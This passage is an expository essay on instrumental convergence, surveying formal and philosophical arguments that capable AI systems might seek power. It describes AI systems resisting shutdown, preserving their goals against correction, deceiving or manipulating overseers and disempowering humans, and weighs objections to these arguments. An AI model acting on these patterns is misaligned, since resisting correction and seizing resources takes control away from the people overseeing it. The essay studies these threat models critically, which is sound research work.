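Even a correct forecast of the result gives very little detail. Yudkowsky points out that "Kasparov wins" covers a vast range of final positions. In chess this doesn't matter, because a win counts the same whether Kasparov has lost one pawn or most of his pieces, and nothing outside the board is at stake. The passenger who is sure his friend will get him to the airport has more reason to care what happens on the way, because the friend could drive safely or could run red lights and knock down a cyclist.

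If Mickey learned that his broom was far more capable than he had thought, he could be more confident that the cauldron would fill, but not that the floor would stay dry. He might even be less able to predict whether it would, since Vinge's principle implies that the steps leading to a flood become harder to foresee as the broom becomes more capable.

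## The case that the intermediate aims can be predicted

Yudkowsky's forecast covers the outcome but not the steps that lead to it. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that people can predict some of the intermediate aims, such as survival and acquiring resources, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom refined the idea in 2012 into the instrumental convergence thesis. If they are right, Mickey could predict some of a very capable broom's behavior even if he had forgotten what he enchanted it to do.

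### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

Omohundro called the aims on his list "basic AI drives". The argument for them requires only that a system compare outcomes, not that it have urges like hunger. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) explains it with Bostrom's example of a paperclip maximizer, a system that always takes the action it predicts will lead to the most paperclips and gives no weight to anything else.

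In a thesis that Thorstad quotes, Bostrom claims that achieving certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of reaching its final goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those instrumental goals.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that a system with a problematic objective has an incentive to seek power by default, because power is useful for pursuing objectives. One objection is that humans may seek power because evolution favoured ancestors who did, and AI systems need not share that history. Carlsmith answers that his argument rests on the usefulness of power, not on an analogy with humans.

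### Survival, goals, self-improvement and resources

A paperclip maximizer has a reason to survive even if it doesn't fear death. It predicts that the world will contain fewer paperclips if someone destroys it than if it keeps working, so it gives higher scores to plans in which it survives. In Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, Yudkowsky treats survival as a special case of a broader aim, which is that capable systems with the same goal should exist in future. A broom that had made enough other brooms with the same goal might therefore let someone chop it up.

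We can predict in the same way that the system will try to preserve its goal. Suppose an engineer plans to make it maximize staples instead of paperclips. The system compares futures by its present goal, and a future in which it makes staples has fewer paperclips, so it ranks the change low. This matters most when the engineer wants to correct a mistake in the goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that the system could then have an incentive to deceive or manipulate the people trying to correct it.

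Self-improvement is a useful aim because a system that finds better plans will make more paperclips. It requires more understanding than the other aims, since the system has to represent that it is a program and that it achieves more on better hardware. Yudkowsky allows that a system could acquire the aim with less understanding, because programmers might add computing power, see better results, and so reinforce whatever behaviour tends to bring in more computing power. In 2016 he thought machine-learning programs were still too weak to show any of this, though researchers have since looked for it in tests of language models.

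Omohundro argues that having more resources helps with almost any goal, because all computation and physical action use space, time, matter and energy. The difficult cases are goals that sound modest. Yudkowsky imagines a system whose only goal is to keep one button pressed for as long as possible. It could build fortresses around the button and store energy to repair it. He says a goal favours using all the available energy if, for every plan, there is a slightly better one that uses one more joule. The button meets this condition because, as with the cauldron, the probability of success can always move a little closer to 1.

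### A machine of unknown purpose

Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine landing on a distant planet and finding huge metal pipes, crossed by superconducting cables that carry high-voltage current. The visitor would conclude that somebody built the structure, even without knowing what it was for. Manufacturing often involves moving materials and energy, and pipes and superconductors do this efficiently, so aliens would have a use for them whether they were making cars or computers.

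The visitor can recognise the means without knowing the end because many different ends lead to the same means. Diamonds and paperclips have almost nothing in common, but the best way to transport energy to a diamond factory is probably also the best way to transport it to a paperclip factory. Someone who knew only that capable aliens were about to build something could therefore predict that they would find an efficient way to move energy.

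Yudkowsky calls convergence a caveat to Vingean uncertainty. He thinks we can predict the category that some of a system's steps will fall into, even if nobody knows whether it maximizes paperclips or diamonds. Suppose a very strong player had to begin a game by choosing between "gather more resources later" and "never gather any more resources". A much weaker player could make a good guess at the better choice because there are only two options. It would still be just as hard to predict how the strong player would then gather resources.

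A forecast of an intermediate aim is more likely to be right the less it specifies. The broom will almost certainly get hold of something to carry water in, but that could mean borrowing a pail or diverting a river, and Mickey would want to know which to expect.

### What Yudkowsky does not claim

By default, a claim that a strategy is convergent applies to most goals, not all. A system with the goal of making paperclips without superconductors will not use superconductors, and someone who treasures a particular oak will not fell it for timber, even if the timber would serve many other goals. Yudkowsky sketches a way to make "most" more precise. His test considers every short program that could practically serve as a utility function, and counts a strategy as convergent if it looks as though the strategy would be preferred under at least 90% of them. He says the 90% is arbitrary, and the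 test relies on someone's judgement of whether a strategy would meet it.

His second caveat is that showing a strategy helps does not show that it is the best means. Paying him $20,000 for a plane ticket would get you to San Francisco, but so would paying someone else $400. To show that a strategy is convergent, one has to argue that no plan outside it works better for most goals. Yudkowsky thinks this is plausible for a broad strategy like acquiring resources, since doing without them is unlikely to work better. It is much less plausible for mining them with pickaxes. The narrower the prediction, the more likely a capable system is to find an alternative the forecaster missed.

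A system does not have to follow convergent strategies. A chess program usually protects its pawns, but it will sacrifice one if that leads to checkmate. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer would have no reason to tear down a working paperclip factory for its metal while it could still use the factory to make paperclips.

Yudkowsky presents convergence as the default, not as a forecast of what companies will build. Engineers might design a system with a limited task and a penalty for affecting the world, and it might then take only what the task required. He claims that this would need deliberate effort, and that a failed attempt would leave the default in place.

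### What happens to a region the agent doesn't care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares wanted to replace the intuition about resources with proofs. Their model divides the world into separate regions. An agent scores the final state of each region, adds up the scores, and picks the strategy with the highest total. Actions in a region may consume resources or produce new ones, which the agent can use in any region.

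They ask what the agent will do in a region to which it is indifferent, meaning that nothing there changes its score. Suppose it can gather resources there by actions that replace whatever they use, as a solar panel eventually generates the energy spent on making it. If the agent can do this without diverting anything its best strategy needs elsewhere, at least one best strategy includes gathering them. If the resources also allow a better outcome elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them, every best strategy includes gathering them. A third theorem extends this result to a region the agent cares about slightly, provided the gain elsewhere is greater than the most that the region's own state could change the agent's score.

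"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" describes an agent in a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields a unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip one. Its score rises with the number of 1s, except that the bits in one region don't affect the score. If there are enough 0s elsewhere to flip, the agent burns every bit in that region, or all but one. If the region's bits do affect the score, the agent burns them or sets them to 1, again with at most one exception. In both cases, anyone who valued the region's original pattern of 0s and 1s would lose it.

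Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer two arguments that a powerful machine would leave people alone. Frank Tipler argued that resources are too abundant to fight over. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that abundance elsewhere is no reason to leave Earth untouched, because the machine could take both unless collecting Earth's resources used up more than it yielded. Sunlight alone supplies about ten million joules per square metre of land each day. Mark Waser argued that cooperation is itself a convergent aim. In the model, the agent trades, but only as long as trading brings in more than taking.

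The proofs are simple, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's reasoning obvious. The theorems are useful because they show that the reasoning depends on two assumptions. The agent must find the best strategy, which no practical program can do in a realistic world, and gathering resources must yield more than it uses up. The agent in the model is also outside the world it acts on, so the model can represent survival and self-improvement only crudely.

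### Eighteen rankings out of 24

The theorems about survival rely on counting goals. For example, an agent might stand in a corridor where it can either shut down or go through a door and settle in room A, B or C. It cares only about which of these four end states it reaches, and it ranks them with no ties.

Four states can be ranked in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. The agent chooses shutdown only if shutdown ranks first, and the other three states can then follow in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders. In the remaining 18 rankings, the agent chooses the door.

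| State ranked first | Rankings | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 6 | Shuts down |
| Room A | 6 | Goes through the door |
| Room B | 6 | Goes through the door |
| Room C | 6 | Goes through the door |

Shutdown comes first in as many rankings as any single room does. The door is still the best first step for most rankings because it leads to all three rooms, though no single room is the best end state for most rankings. This is a small example of Yudkowsky's caveat, since an observer who knew nothing about the ranking would have reason to expect the system to go through the door, but not to expect it to end up in any particular room.

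The count depends on several assumptions:

- The journey costs nothing, and it makes no difference how long it takes.
- The agent can reach every room, knows this, and picks the state it ranks highest.
- No two states tie.
- All 24 rankings carry equal weight.
- Shutdown is one state and life behind the door is three.

The forecast depends mostly on how likely each ranking is and how we count the states. Eighteen of the 24 rankings favour the door, but turning that into a 75% chance requires a reason to think each ranking equally likely. An engineer who wants an agent to accept shutdown will try to give it one of the six rankings that put shutdown first, and if the engineer usually succeeds, 75% is a poor forecast. The number of states depends on how someone describes the world. If the rooms are so alike that we should count them as one, only one ranking in two favours the door.

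### Power as a number

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed this kind of counting into a general theory. They work with Markov decision processes, which are models made up of states, the actions available in each state, and the chance that each action leads to each next state. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure the power of being in state s as

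POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The terms have these meanings:

- R is a reward function, and R(s) is the reward for being in state s now.
- γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. A reward one step away counts γ times as much as a reward now, and a reward two steps away counts γ² times as much.
- V*(s, γ) is the largest total of discounted rewards that an agent starting in s could collect if it acted perfectly.
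- The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward just for being in s, whatever it does next.
- E is the average over a range of reward functions, because power concerns many possible goals.
- The fraction at the front puts the total back on the scale of a single reward. A reward of 1 at every later step adds up to γ + γ² + γ³ and so on, which equals γ / (1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ) / γ turns this back into 1.

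In the corridor example, suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down gets the same reward at every step, so its power is the average of one random number, or 1/2. An agent that has just gone through the door has more power, because it can pick the best of three rooms, and the highest of three such numbers is 3/4 on average.

Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options tend to have more power. One state has more options than another if its possible futures include a copy of the other's, with the states relabelled. They also prove that, under similar conditions, keeping options open tends to be optimal. Here "tends" means that, among all the ways of reassigning any reward function's numbers to different states, at least as many favour the action with more options as favour the other.

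The proof swaps rewards between matching states, which turns any reward function that favours the action with fewer options into one that favours the action with more. Different reward functions yield different swapped versions, so at least as many reward functions favour the action with more options as favour the one with fewer.

A further result, which covers the corridor, applies to agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited time. These agents tend not to end up in any particular end state if others are available, and they tend to avoid shutdown because nothing leads out of it. In the video game Pac-Man, where touching a ghost ends the game, most reward functions therefore favour staying alive for now, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real scoring.

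Seeking power isn't always the best choice, even in this theory. Turner and colleagues describe a fork where one road leads to three end states and a quicker road leads to only two of them. The slower road gives more power, 3/4 against 2/3. But when rewards are random, the quicker road leads to the best end state two times out of three, and in those cases the slower road is a detour.

The formula also counts anything a perfect policy could achieve as part of an agent's power. Some policy would lead a reader to buy the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say the reader has the power to win. Turner and colleagues offer a variant that instead uses the best policy the agent knows about.

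They proved their theorems only for optimal agents in finite, fully observable worlds, and real trained systems are rarely optimal. They acknowledge that some reassignments may be more likely than others, because designers try to choose good reward functions. They conjecture, but have not proved, that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

### Agents that fall short of optimal

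*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement that the agent be optimal. It covers any procedure that makes a choice based on some setting, such as a reward function. The procedure is retargetable if rearranging the setting can switch its choice from one group of outcomes to another.

Their theorem also gives the size of the tendency. If each setting that leads to shutdown has n rearrangements that lead through the door, and no two settings share a rearrangement, then at least n times as many settings lead through the door as to shutdown. In the corridor, n is 3 because shutdown can swap places in the ranking with room A, B or C, and 18 settings lead through the door compared with 6 that lead to shutdown.

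Even some foolish procedures qualify, such as one that picks an end state at random. It will usually pick a room, because most end states are rooms. A procedure that always picks shutdown does not qualify, because no setting changes its choice.

A forecaster has to know whether a program's settings apply to actions or to their consequences. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game whose opening scene offers five actions. Suppose that the character will die unless it climbs down the ladder. If the program chooses by the reward it attaches to each immediate action, most settings favour one of the other four, and the character dies. If it chooses by where the character ends up, most settings favour the ladder, and the character survives.

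The game also suggests how the tendency might grow with ability. DQN, an early deep-learning program, couldn't find its way out of the first room, so no choice of rewards could get it to leave. A program that explores better might stay for a key if keys are worth more than swords, and leave to find a sword if swords are worth more. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, because a useful method can train an agent for many different tasks. If so, the lack of survival-seeking in weak agents is little reason to expect the same of stronger ones, since the weak agents may have been unable to learn how to survive.

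### Goals that training leaves open

Training shapes a system's goal, so the goal is not random, and one might expect training to remove the goals that lead to trouble. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) examines how far training would do this. It defines the training-compatible goal set as all the goals for which the agent's behaviour in training was the best possible.

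In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent earned a reward in training for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. Its behavior in training was consistent with aiming for either the coin or the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then place a trained agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. Training never covered the states ahead, so a goal stays compatible with training even if the rewards of those states are rearranged. If a compatible goal favours shutdown, another can be made by swapping shutdown's reward with that of a state the agent can return to repeatedly. In this model the agent collects the shutdown reward only once, so the new goal favours carrying on if the agent gives enough weight to the future. With n states that the agent can return to repeatedly, at least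 n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown. For three such states, that is at least three quarters.

This only partly answers the objection that goals are not random. The theorem assumes that the agent has learned a goal, that every goal compatible with its training is equally likely, and that no situation from training can be reached from the new one. The last assumption is demanding, since including shutdown in training would fix some of the rewards that the proof assumes can be rearranged. The result is most worrying for systems trained in one kind of setting and used in a very different one.

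Krakovna and Kramar list these as simplifying assumptions that they hope others will relax. The philosophers Dmitri Gallow and David Thorstad doubt that such results support forecasts of dangerous behaviour. However, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney expects convergence to be more predictive where agents could gain near-absolute power.

### The case as its holders make it now

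Yudkowsky and Soares restate the argument in *Instrumental Convergence*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare AI systems to drivers, who have many different destinations but nearly all need to stop for fuel. They think current training methods could give a superintelligence any of an enormous variety of final goals, which researchers can't predict or shape well. Its instrumental goals should be easier to predict.

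Yudkowsky and Soares list Omohundro's aims, along with some that concern rivals and the choice of plans. A superintelligence would have reason to prevent people from building others like it, since it might have to share resources with them or lose to them. It would favour plans that are more likely to work, which often means faster plans that have fewer chances to go wrong and leave fewer decisions to anyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that such a system could threaten people without any wish to harm them.

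This forecast is much more detailed than the theorems provide. The theorems concern the choice between keeping and losing options in simple models, and none of them shows that removing human control is the best way to keep options open. To reach that conclusion, Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the system understands its situation, is capable enough to act on that understanding, and has at least some goals that more resources would always help it achieve.

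They say these aims help with "almost" any goal, and they stress the "almost". They think a superintelligence could care deeply about people and take their interests into account. But they don't expect a race to build superintelligence to produce one like that, and they think that without that care, the outcome would be bad for people across a wide range of final goals.

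## Objections to predicting behaviour from convergent aims

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he says he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. He uses the example to separate three claims about AI systems that are easy to confuse:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as resources, would raise an agent's chances of reaching its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
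- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Bostrom infers Goal Pursuit directly from Goal Realization. Thorstad objects that an agent usually has several goals and will not always sacrifice the others for one. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a much stronger claim than Goal Pursuit. Most people want to be paid, but few would greatly harm others for money, and very few try to rule the world, partly because most people find that unappealing.

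Defenders of convergence reply that a badly designed system would lack scruples. If a paperclip maximizer finds resources useful, its goal gives it no reason to leave some for people. Thorstad accepts that AI systems may well have goals that differ from what people want, but thinks the size of the difference matters. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would have the wrong goal but threaten nobody. A catastrophe requires a system that hardly minds disempowering people, or one that can come to value something else enough to do it anyway. Thorstad says no known case of a system learning the wrong goal comes close to this, and that many cases involve very simple systems.

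### Dreamland

Thorstad thinks Turner and colleagues' theorems do little to support their conjecture that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. Power in their sense helps with almost any goal, so an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it too. It would also have a reason to avoid shutdown, since it couldn't save whales once it was off. If a system is already doing harm, its resistance to shutdown makes the harm harder to stop, but the resistance is not evidence that a system will do harm.

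Thorstad also objects to the way the theorems count states. In the corridor example, 18 of the 24 possible rankings favoured the door to the three rooms over shutdown. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can move between freely but can never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine states, the corridor has 12 possible end states, and one of Dreamland's nine comes first in three quarters of the rankings. Most rankings then favour giving up all influence over the outside world.

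Turner and colleagues have two possible answers to this. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then engineers could make agents harmless by teaching them about it. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would notice that Dreamland's states are all much the same, and would value them about as much as a single shutdown state. Thorstad has some sympathy with this second answer. But if it is right, the number of states an option leads to is a poor guide to what an agent will do, and the argument about shutdown depended on that number.

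A defender of the counting argument could point out that a real Dreamland would run on a computer that needs electricity and that somebody could unplug, so an agent that wanted to go on counting sheep would have a reason to protect the computer. This is a good reason to doubt that Dreamland would work as a safety measure. But it does not support the counting argument, because the agent's reason to protect the computer depends on what the agent wants and how the world works, not on how many states there are.

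### Values an agent could have had

The theorems compare an agent's values with rearranged versions of them, but an agent acts on the values it has. Thorstad imagines that he can either help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. If someone swapped the two numbers, he would rob her, but this is no evidence that he will.

He then adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500. There are 24 ways to assign the four numbers to the four actions, and 18 of them give a crime the highest number. The figures are the same as in the corridor example, yet nobody would conclude that Thorstad has a 75% chance of committing a crime.

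The rearranged values would matter if the agent could easily have had them. Thorstad thinks the most natural reading of the theorems is that an agent that accepts shutdown does so by luck, because a slightly different design or training environment would have given it values that favour resisting. He doubts this is true of an intelligent agent that is reasonably good at learning values and has reasonably well-chosen training, even if neither the learning nor the training is perfect.

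Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is a partial reply. It covers only the goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training, but it treats all those goals as equally likely. When people first get an opportunity to blackmail someone, the odds that they will do it are not even, because they apply what they already care about to the new situation. An AI system may carry over the wrong goal, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin to the end of the level. The disagreement is therefore partly about how trained systems generalize, which counting goals cannot settle.

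### An agent with random desires

One can also question convergence while assuming that an agent's goals are random. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He assumes that every outcome is equally likely to please her, and that how much she likes one outcome is independent of how much she likes the others.

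Gallow also lets Sia care about how an outcome comes about. The agent in the corridor cared only about where it ended up, but Sia might want to calculate the digits of pi and dislike taking time off to seize more computers. Gallow proves that if Sia's desires are random, she is as likely to prefer the first of two complete plans as the second, even if one would bring her far more power. With more than two options, though, some choices are more likely than others.

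Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act with a certain outcome has one random value, which may be very high or very low. The value of an act with several possible outcomes is an average of several random values, which tends to lie nearer the middle, so that act is less likely to be the best or the worst. The effect is modest. If Sia's liking for each outcome follows the same normal distribution, and she must choose between one act with a certain outcome and two that depend on a coin toss, she will choose the certain act about 37% of the time and each of the others about 32%. In Gallow's own illustration, the chances for three acts are 38%, 33% and 29%. He also proves that in a single choice between three acts, each has at least a 25% chance, so none can have more than 50%.

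An agent with random desires will also tend to keep them. In Gallow's example, Sia can keep her desires and then choose between a and b, or change them so that she will choose a. Keeping them lets her have the better of two outcomes, while changing them leaves her only one, so she keeps them more than half the time. If her liking for each of the three possible outcomes follows the same distribution, each is equally likely to be her favourite. She keeps her desires in two of the three, so she keeps them two times in three.

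For the same reason, Sia tends to prefer options that leave her more choices later, and this tendency can be strong. Suppose someone offers her a different prize each day, and the game ends when she takes one. With ten prizes, the first has a 10% chance of being her favourite, so there is a 90% chance that she waits on the first day.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement. A preference for having more choices later can even lead Sia to risk her life. In his example, she can either stop, which ends the game with her alive, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. Each time she survives, she faces the same choice again. Playing can lead to many more choices than stopping, so if Sia picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, she will probably play.

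It is also unclear whether these biases would lead her to get rid of people. A world without people might be more predictable, but a plan to remove them would depend on how they responded. People might threaten her future choices, but dealing with them also creates choices. Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis contains some truth but gives only weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

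### Complete plans and first steps

A commenter on a draft of Gallow's paper objected that none of his examples includes anything like improving one's technology. The commenter proposed a world lasting a million steps, in which an agent can invest early in technology or resources and so gain more control over what follows. The commenter expected most random agents to invest.

Gallow replied that one bias would favour investing, because an investment opens up later choices and so more plans begin with one, while another would count against it, because those plans leave more to chance. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

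The commenter answered with a version of the world in which neither bias applies. Everything is predictable, and the agent has the same number of actions whether it invests or not, but investing makes each later change to the world ten times as large. A particular list of a million small changes is as likely to suit a random agent as a particular list that begins with an investment, as Gallow's theorem implies. But almost every agent's best plan could still begin with an investment. Similarly, in the corridor, shutdown ranks first as often as any single room does, but most rankings favour the door.

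Which of them is right about this world depends on whether an agent values similar outcomes similarly. If how much Sia likes one possible history of the world is independent of how much she likes the others, as Gallow assumes, she has no general reason to want larger changes, which merely lead to different histories. If she likes similar histories about equally, small changes hardly affect anything she cares about, and she has reason to work towards larger ones. Other commenters thought independence unrealistic because, for example, a person who likes a house with a blue door will probably like the same house with a green one.

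In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) tries to make the argument without assuming that desires are random. If a goal takes time to achieve, switching the system off early means less of it will be achieved. This is true however common or rare such goals are. People's power to switch the system off or change its goal therefore makes the original goal less likely to be achieved, other things being equal. The argument applies only to a system that treats its goal as settled and sees no value in correction, since a system that is unsure of its goal may do better to let people overrule it.

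Clark concedes to Gallow that we cannot predict a system's behaviour from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size. A system might respond to this incentive by removing its overseers, obeying them so well that they never intervene, making itself indispensable or influencing what they decide. Clark's argument does not let us predict which it would choose, because that depends on the disadvantages of each.

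### Power as a set of lotteries

Christian Tarsney takes a middle position in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, which responds to Gallow and to the objections in Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney calls a list of probabilities for the possible final outcomes a "lottery". An agent in a given position can usually bring about any of a range of lotteries, and it has more power if that range is wider.

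Tarsney assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and that a forecaster knows almost nothing about its utilities. The forecaster considers an assignment of utilities to outcomes just as probable if the utilities are swapped between outcomes, and cannot rule out any range of utilities in advance. Tarsney also assumes that the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others but, unlike Gallow, does not assume that the utilities are independent of each other. He then compares four ways in which one position might give an agent more power than another.

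| Lotteries available in the stronger position | What Tarsney proves about a random agent |
|---|---|
| All those in the weaker position, and some others | It is more likely to choose the stronger position (Proposition 1) |
| All those in the weaker position, with room to shift the probabilities slightly in every direction | It is almost certain to choose the stronger position (Proposition 2) |
| All those in the weaker position after swapping some outcomes, and some others | It is at least as likely to choose the stronger position, but may be no more likely (Proposition 3) |
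| All those in the weaker position after swapping some outcomes, with room to shift the probabilities in every direction | It is more likely to choose the stronger position (Proposition 4) |

Survival roughly fits Proposition 1. A destroyed agent can't influence anything, so only one lottery remains. A surviving agent could usually get much the same lottery by doing nothing, and it would have other options too. Free information fits similarly, because an agent can always ignore what it learns and act as it would have anyway.

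To illustrate Proposition 2, suppose an agent's weaker position gives each of three outcomes a probability of 1/3. In the stronger position, the agent can raise any one outcome to 40%, leaving the other two at 30% each. Any agent that prefers some outcomes to others can do better in the stronger position, so it would accept at least a small risk of something bad to get there. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power may resemble this case, though he admits that treating them as useful for every goal is a considerable idealization.

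Propositions 3 and 4 allow outcomes to be swapped because a forecaster who does not know an agent's goals has no reason to think that controlling one outcome is more useful than controlling another. But when swaps are allowed, extra options can be worthless. In one of Tarsney's examples, an agent that goes up gets outcome 1 with probability 1/2, outcome 2 with probability 1/3 and outcome 3 with probability 1/6. If it goes down, it can choose between two lotteries, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower ones, so going down seems to give the agent more power. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 will go up, one with the opposite preference will go down, and the two preferences are equally likely.

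Gallow warned that some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney admits that Propositions 1 and 2 are elementary but thinks they capture something important about convergence. The propositions' main weakness is that they rarely apply exactly. Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so neither position includes everything the other offers.

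### Easy to please and hard to please

Suppose such a case has three outcomes. Option A lets an agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other two equally likely, with probability 1/2 each. Option B lets it give one outcome a probability of 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. B can therefore make an outcome more likely than A can, but it can't rule one out completely.

An agent that values the outcomes at (0, 1, 1) is easy to please, because only one outcome is bad. It does better with A, which lets it remove the bad outcome and guarantees a value of 1. With B, it favours one of the good outcomes, for an expected utility of 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5. An agent that values the outcomes at (1, 0, 0) is hard to please, because only one outcome is good. It does better with B, which gives it an expected utility of 3/5. With A, it can at best remove one of the two bad outcomes, for an expected utility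 of 1/2.

| Values of the three outcomes | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 4/5 | A |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1/2 | 3/5 | B |

A random agent will probably choose A if nearly all agents are easy to please, and B if nearly all are hard to please. Tarsney's assumptions allow either case. His Proposition 5 shows more generally that no ranking can both compare every pair of positions by power and reliably predict, in every case, which position a random agent is more likely to choose, unless the forecaster knows more about where the agent's utilities come from.

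In the three-outcome case, we need only one number to predict the agent's choice. We can rescale any agent's values so that the worst outcome is worth 0 and the best is worth 1 without changing its choices. Let m be the value of the middle outcome on this scale. Option A is then worth (1 + m)/2 and option B is worth 3/5 + m/5, so the agent prefers A if m is greater than 1/3. If each of the three original values is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, then m is also equally likely to be anywhere in that range, and the agent chooses A two times in three. This prediction depends on an assumption about the agent's values that is not part of Tarsney's general results.

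### When near-absolute power is within reach

Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. With absolute power, the easily pleased agent and the hard-to-please agent could both get a value of 1, so neither would do better with A or B instead. No real agent is likely to have absolute power, but near-absolute power is almost as attractive.

Suppose option C lets an agent give any outcome it likes a probability of 98%, leaving 1% for each of the others. The hard-to-please agent's expected utility from C is 0.98, much more than the 0.6 from B. The easily pleased agent gets 0.99 from C and 1 from A, so it still slightly prefers A. An agent prefers A to C only if m is above about 0.98. With the same random values as before, about 98% of agents choose C over A, and all of them choose C over B. The forecast has become much more reliable, although the forecaster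 knows no more about the agent's goals.

This calculation assumes the agent can have option C without risking or giving up anything. A real agent would probably have to take a risk to gain that much power, and its choice would depend on what it stood to lose. If an agent's present position is worth 0.3 and a failed attempt would leave it with 0, it should try for absolute power whenever its chance of success is above 30%. If its present position is worth 0.95, it needs a chance above 95%. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to predict the behaviour of highly capable agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, unless they already have very good prospects or would lose a lot by trying. He expects it to be less useful in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't come close to absolute power and seeking more power often means giving up other things, such as a quiet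 life.

Tarsney does not claim that an agent seeking power in his sense will take it from others. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by suggesting it. Each has absolute power over the pizza, at no one else's expense. When agents want different things and refuse to defer, one agent's power comes partly at the expense of another's. An agent might also dislike power-seeking in itself, in which case no prediction about its choice could be certain. Tarsney suggests that a forecaster who knows nothing about the agent's goals has no reason to think this dislike more likely than a corresponding attraction to power.

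### Whether a rational agent must keep its goal

Omohundro and Bostrom expected a rational agent to protect its final goal, and Gallow's results partly agree with them. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require this, because it requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. If a paperclip maximizer starts to care about staples instead of paperclips, it no longer has the goal of making paperclips, so it can stop making them without failing to pursue a goal it has.

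Defenders of convergence can reply that when the agent decides whether to accept a change of goal, it still wants paperclips and so has a reason to refuse. This is a good reply for an agent that compares whole futures by its present goal, as the paperclip maximizer does. It does not apply if the goal changes without the agent choosing the change, or if the agent thinks only about the means to its current goal and never considers which goal it will have later. Tarsney's propositions do not settle the matter, since he assumes that agents are certain their utilities will stay the same.

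### What it means to promote a goal

Bostrom's argument depends on the claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal a superintelligent agent might have. Nathaniel Sharadin questions this claim in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024). Someone has a reason to act only if the action promotes one of their goals. Wanting to stay dry, for example, gives someone no reason to put up an umbrella full of holes. Sharadin considers two kinds of account of what it is to promote a goal, one based on probability and the other on "fit", and argues that accepting either undermines Bostrom's conclusion.

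Even if promoting a goal simply means making it more likely, whether an action promotes a goal depends on what we compare it with. Suppose a broom has a 99% chance of filling a cauldron if it fetches a pail, a 60% chance if it first tries to buy every well in the district, and no chance if it does nothing. Trying to buy the wells promotes the goal compared with doing nothing, but hinders it compared with fetching the pail. If "promotes" means only "does better than doing nothing", acquiring resources may promote almost any goal, but we can't infer from this that an agent will try to acquire them.

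A defender could drop the idea of promotion and predict that an agent will take the option with the highest expected utility, as Tarsney does. This avoids Sharadin's question, but the forecaster now has to know the other options. Sharadin himself points out that a single odd goal for which resources are useless would not refute Bostrom, whose claim covers a wide range of goals and situations but not all.

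Sharadin also notes that philosophers have often used similar arguments to reach optimistic conclusions. On a common reading of Kant, people with limited abilities will sometimes need help whatever their goals are, so they all have a reason to want a world in which people help each other. Bostrom accepts that a superintelligent agent might cooperate with people for instrumental reasons, but he worries that it would stop as soon as it expected to do better without them. The agent's final goal could be the same in both situations, so to predict its behaviour, we would have to know how much it still depended on people.

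### What a forecaster would need to know

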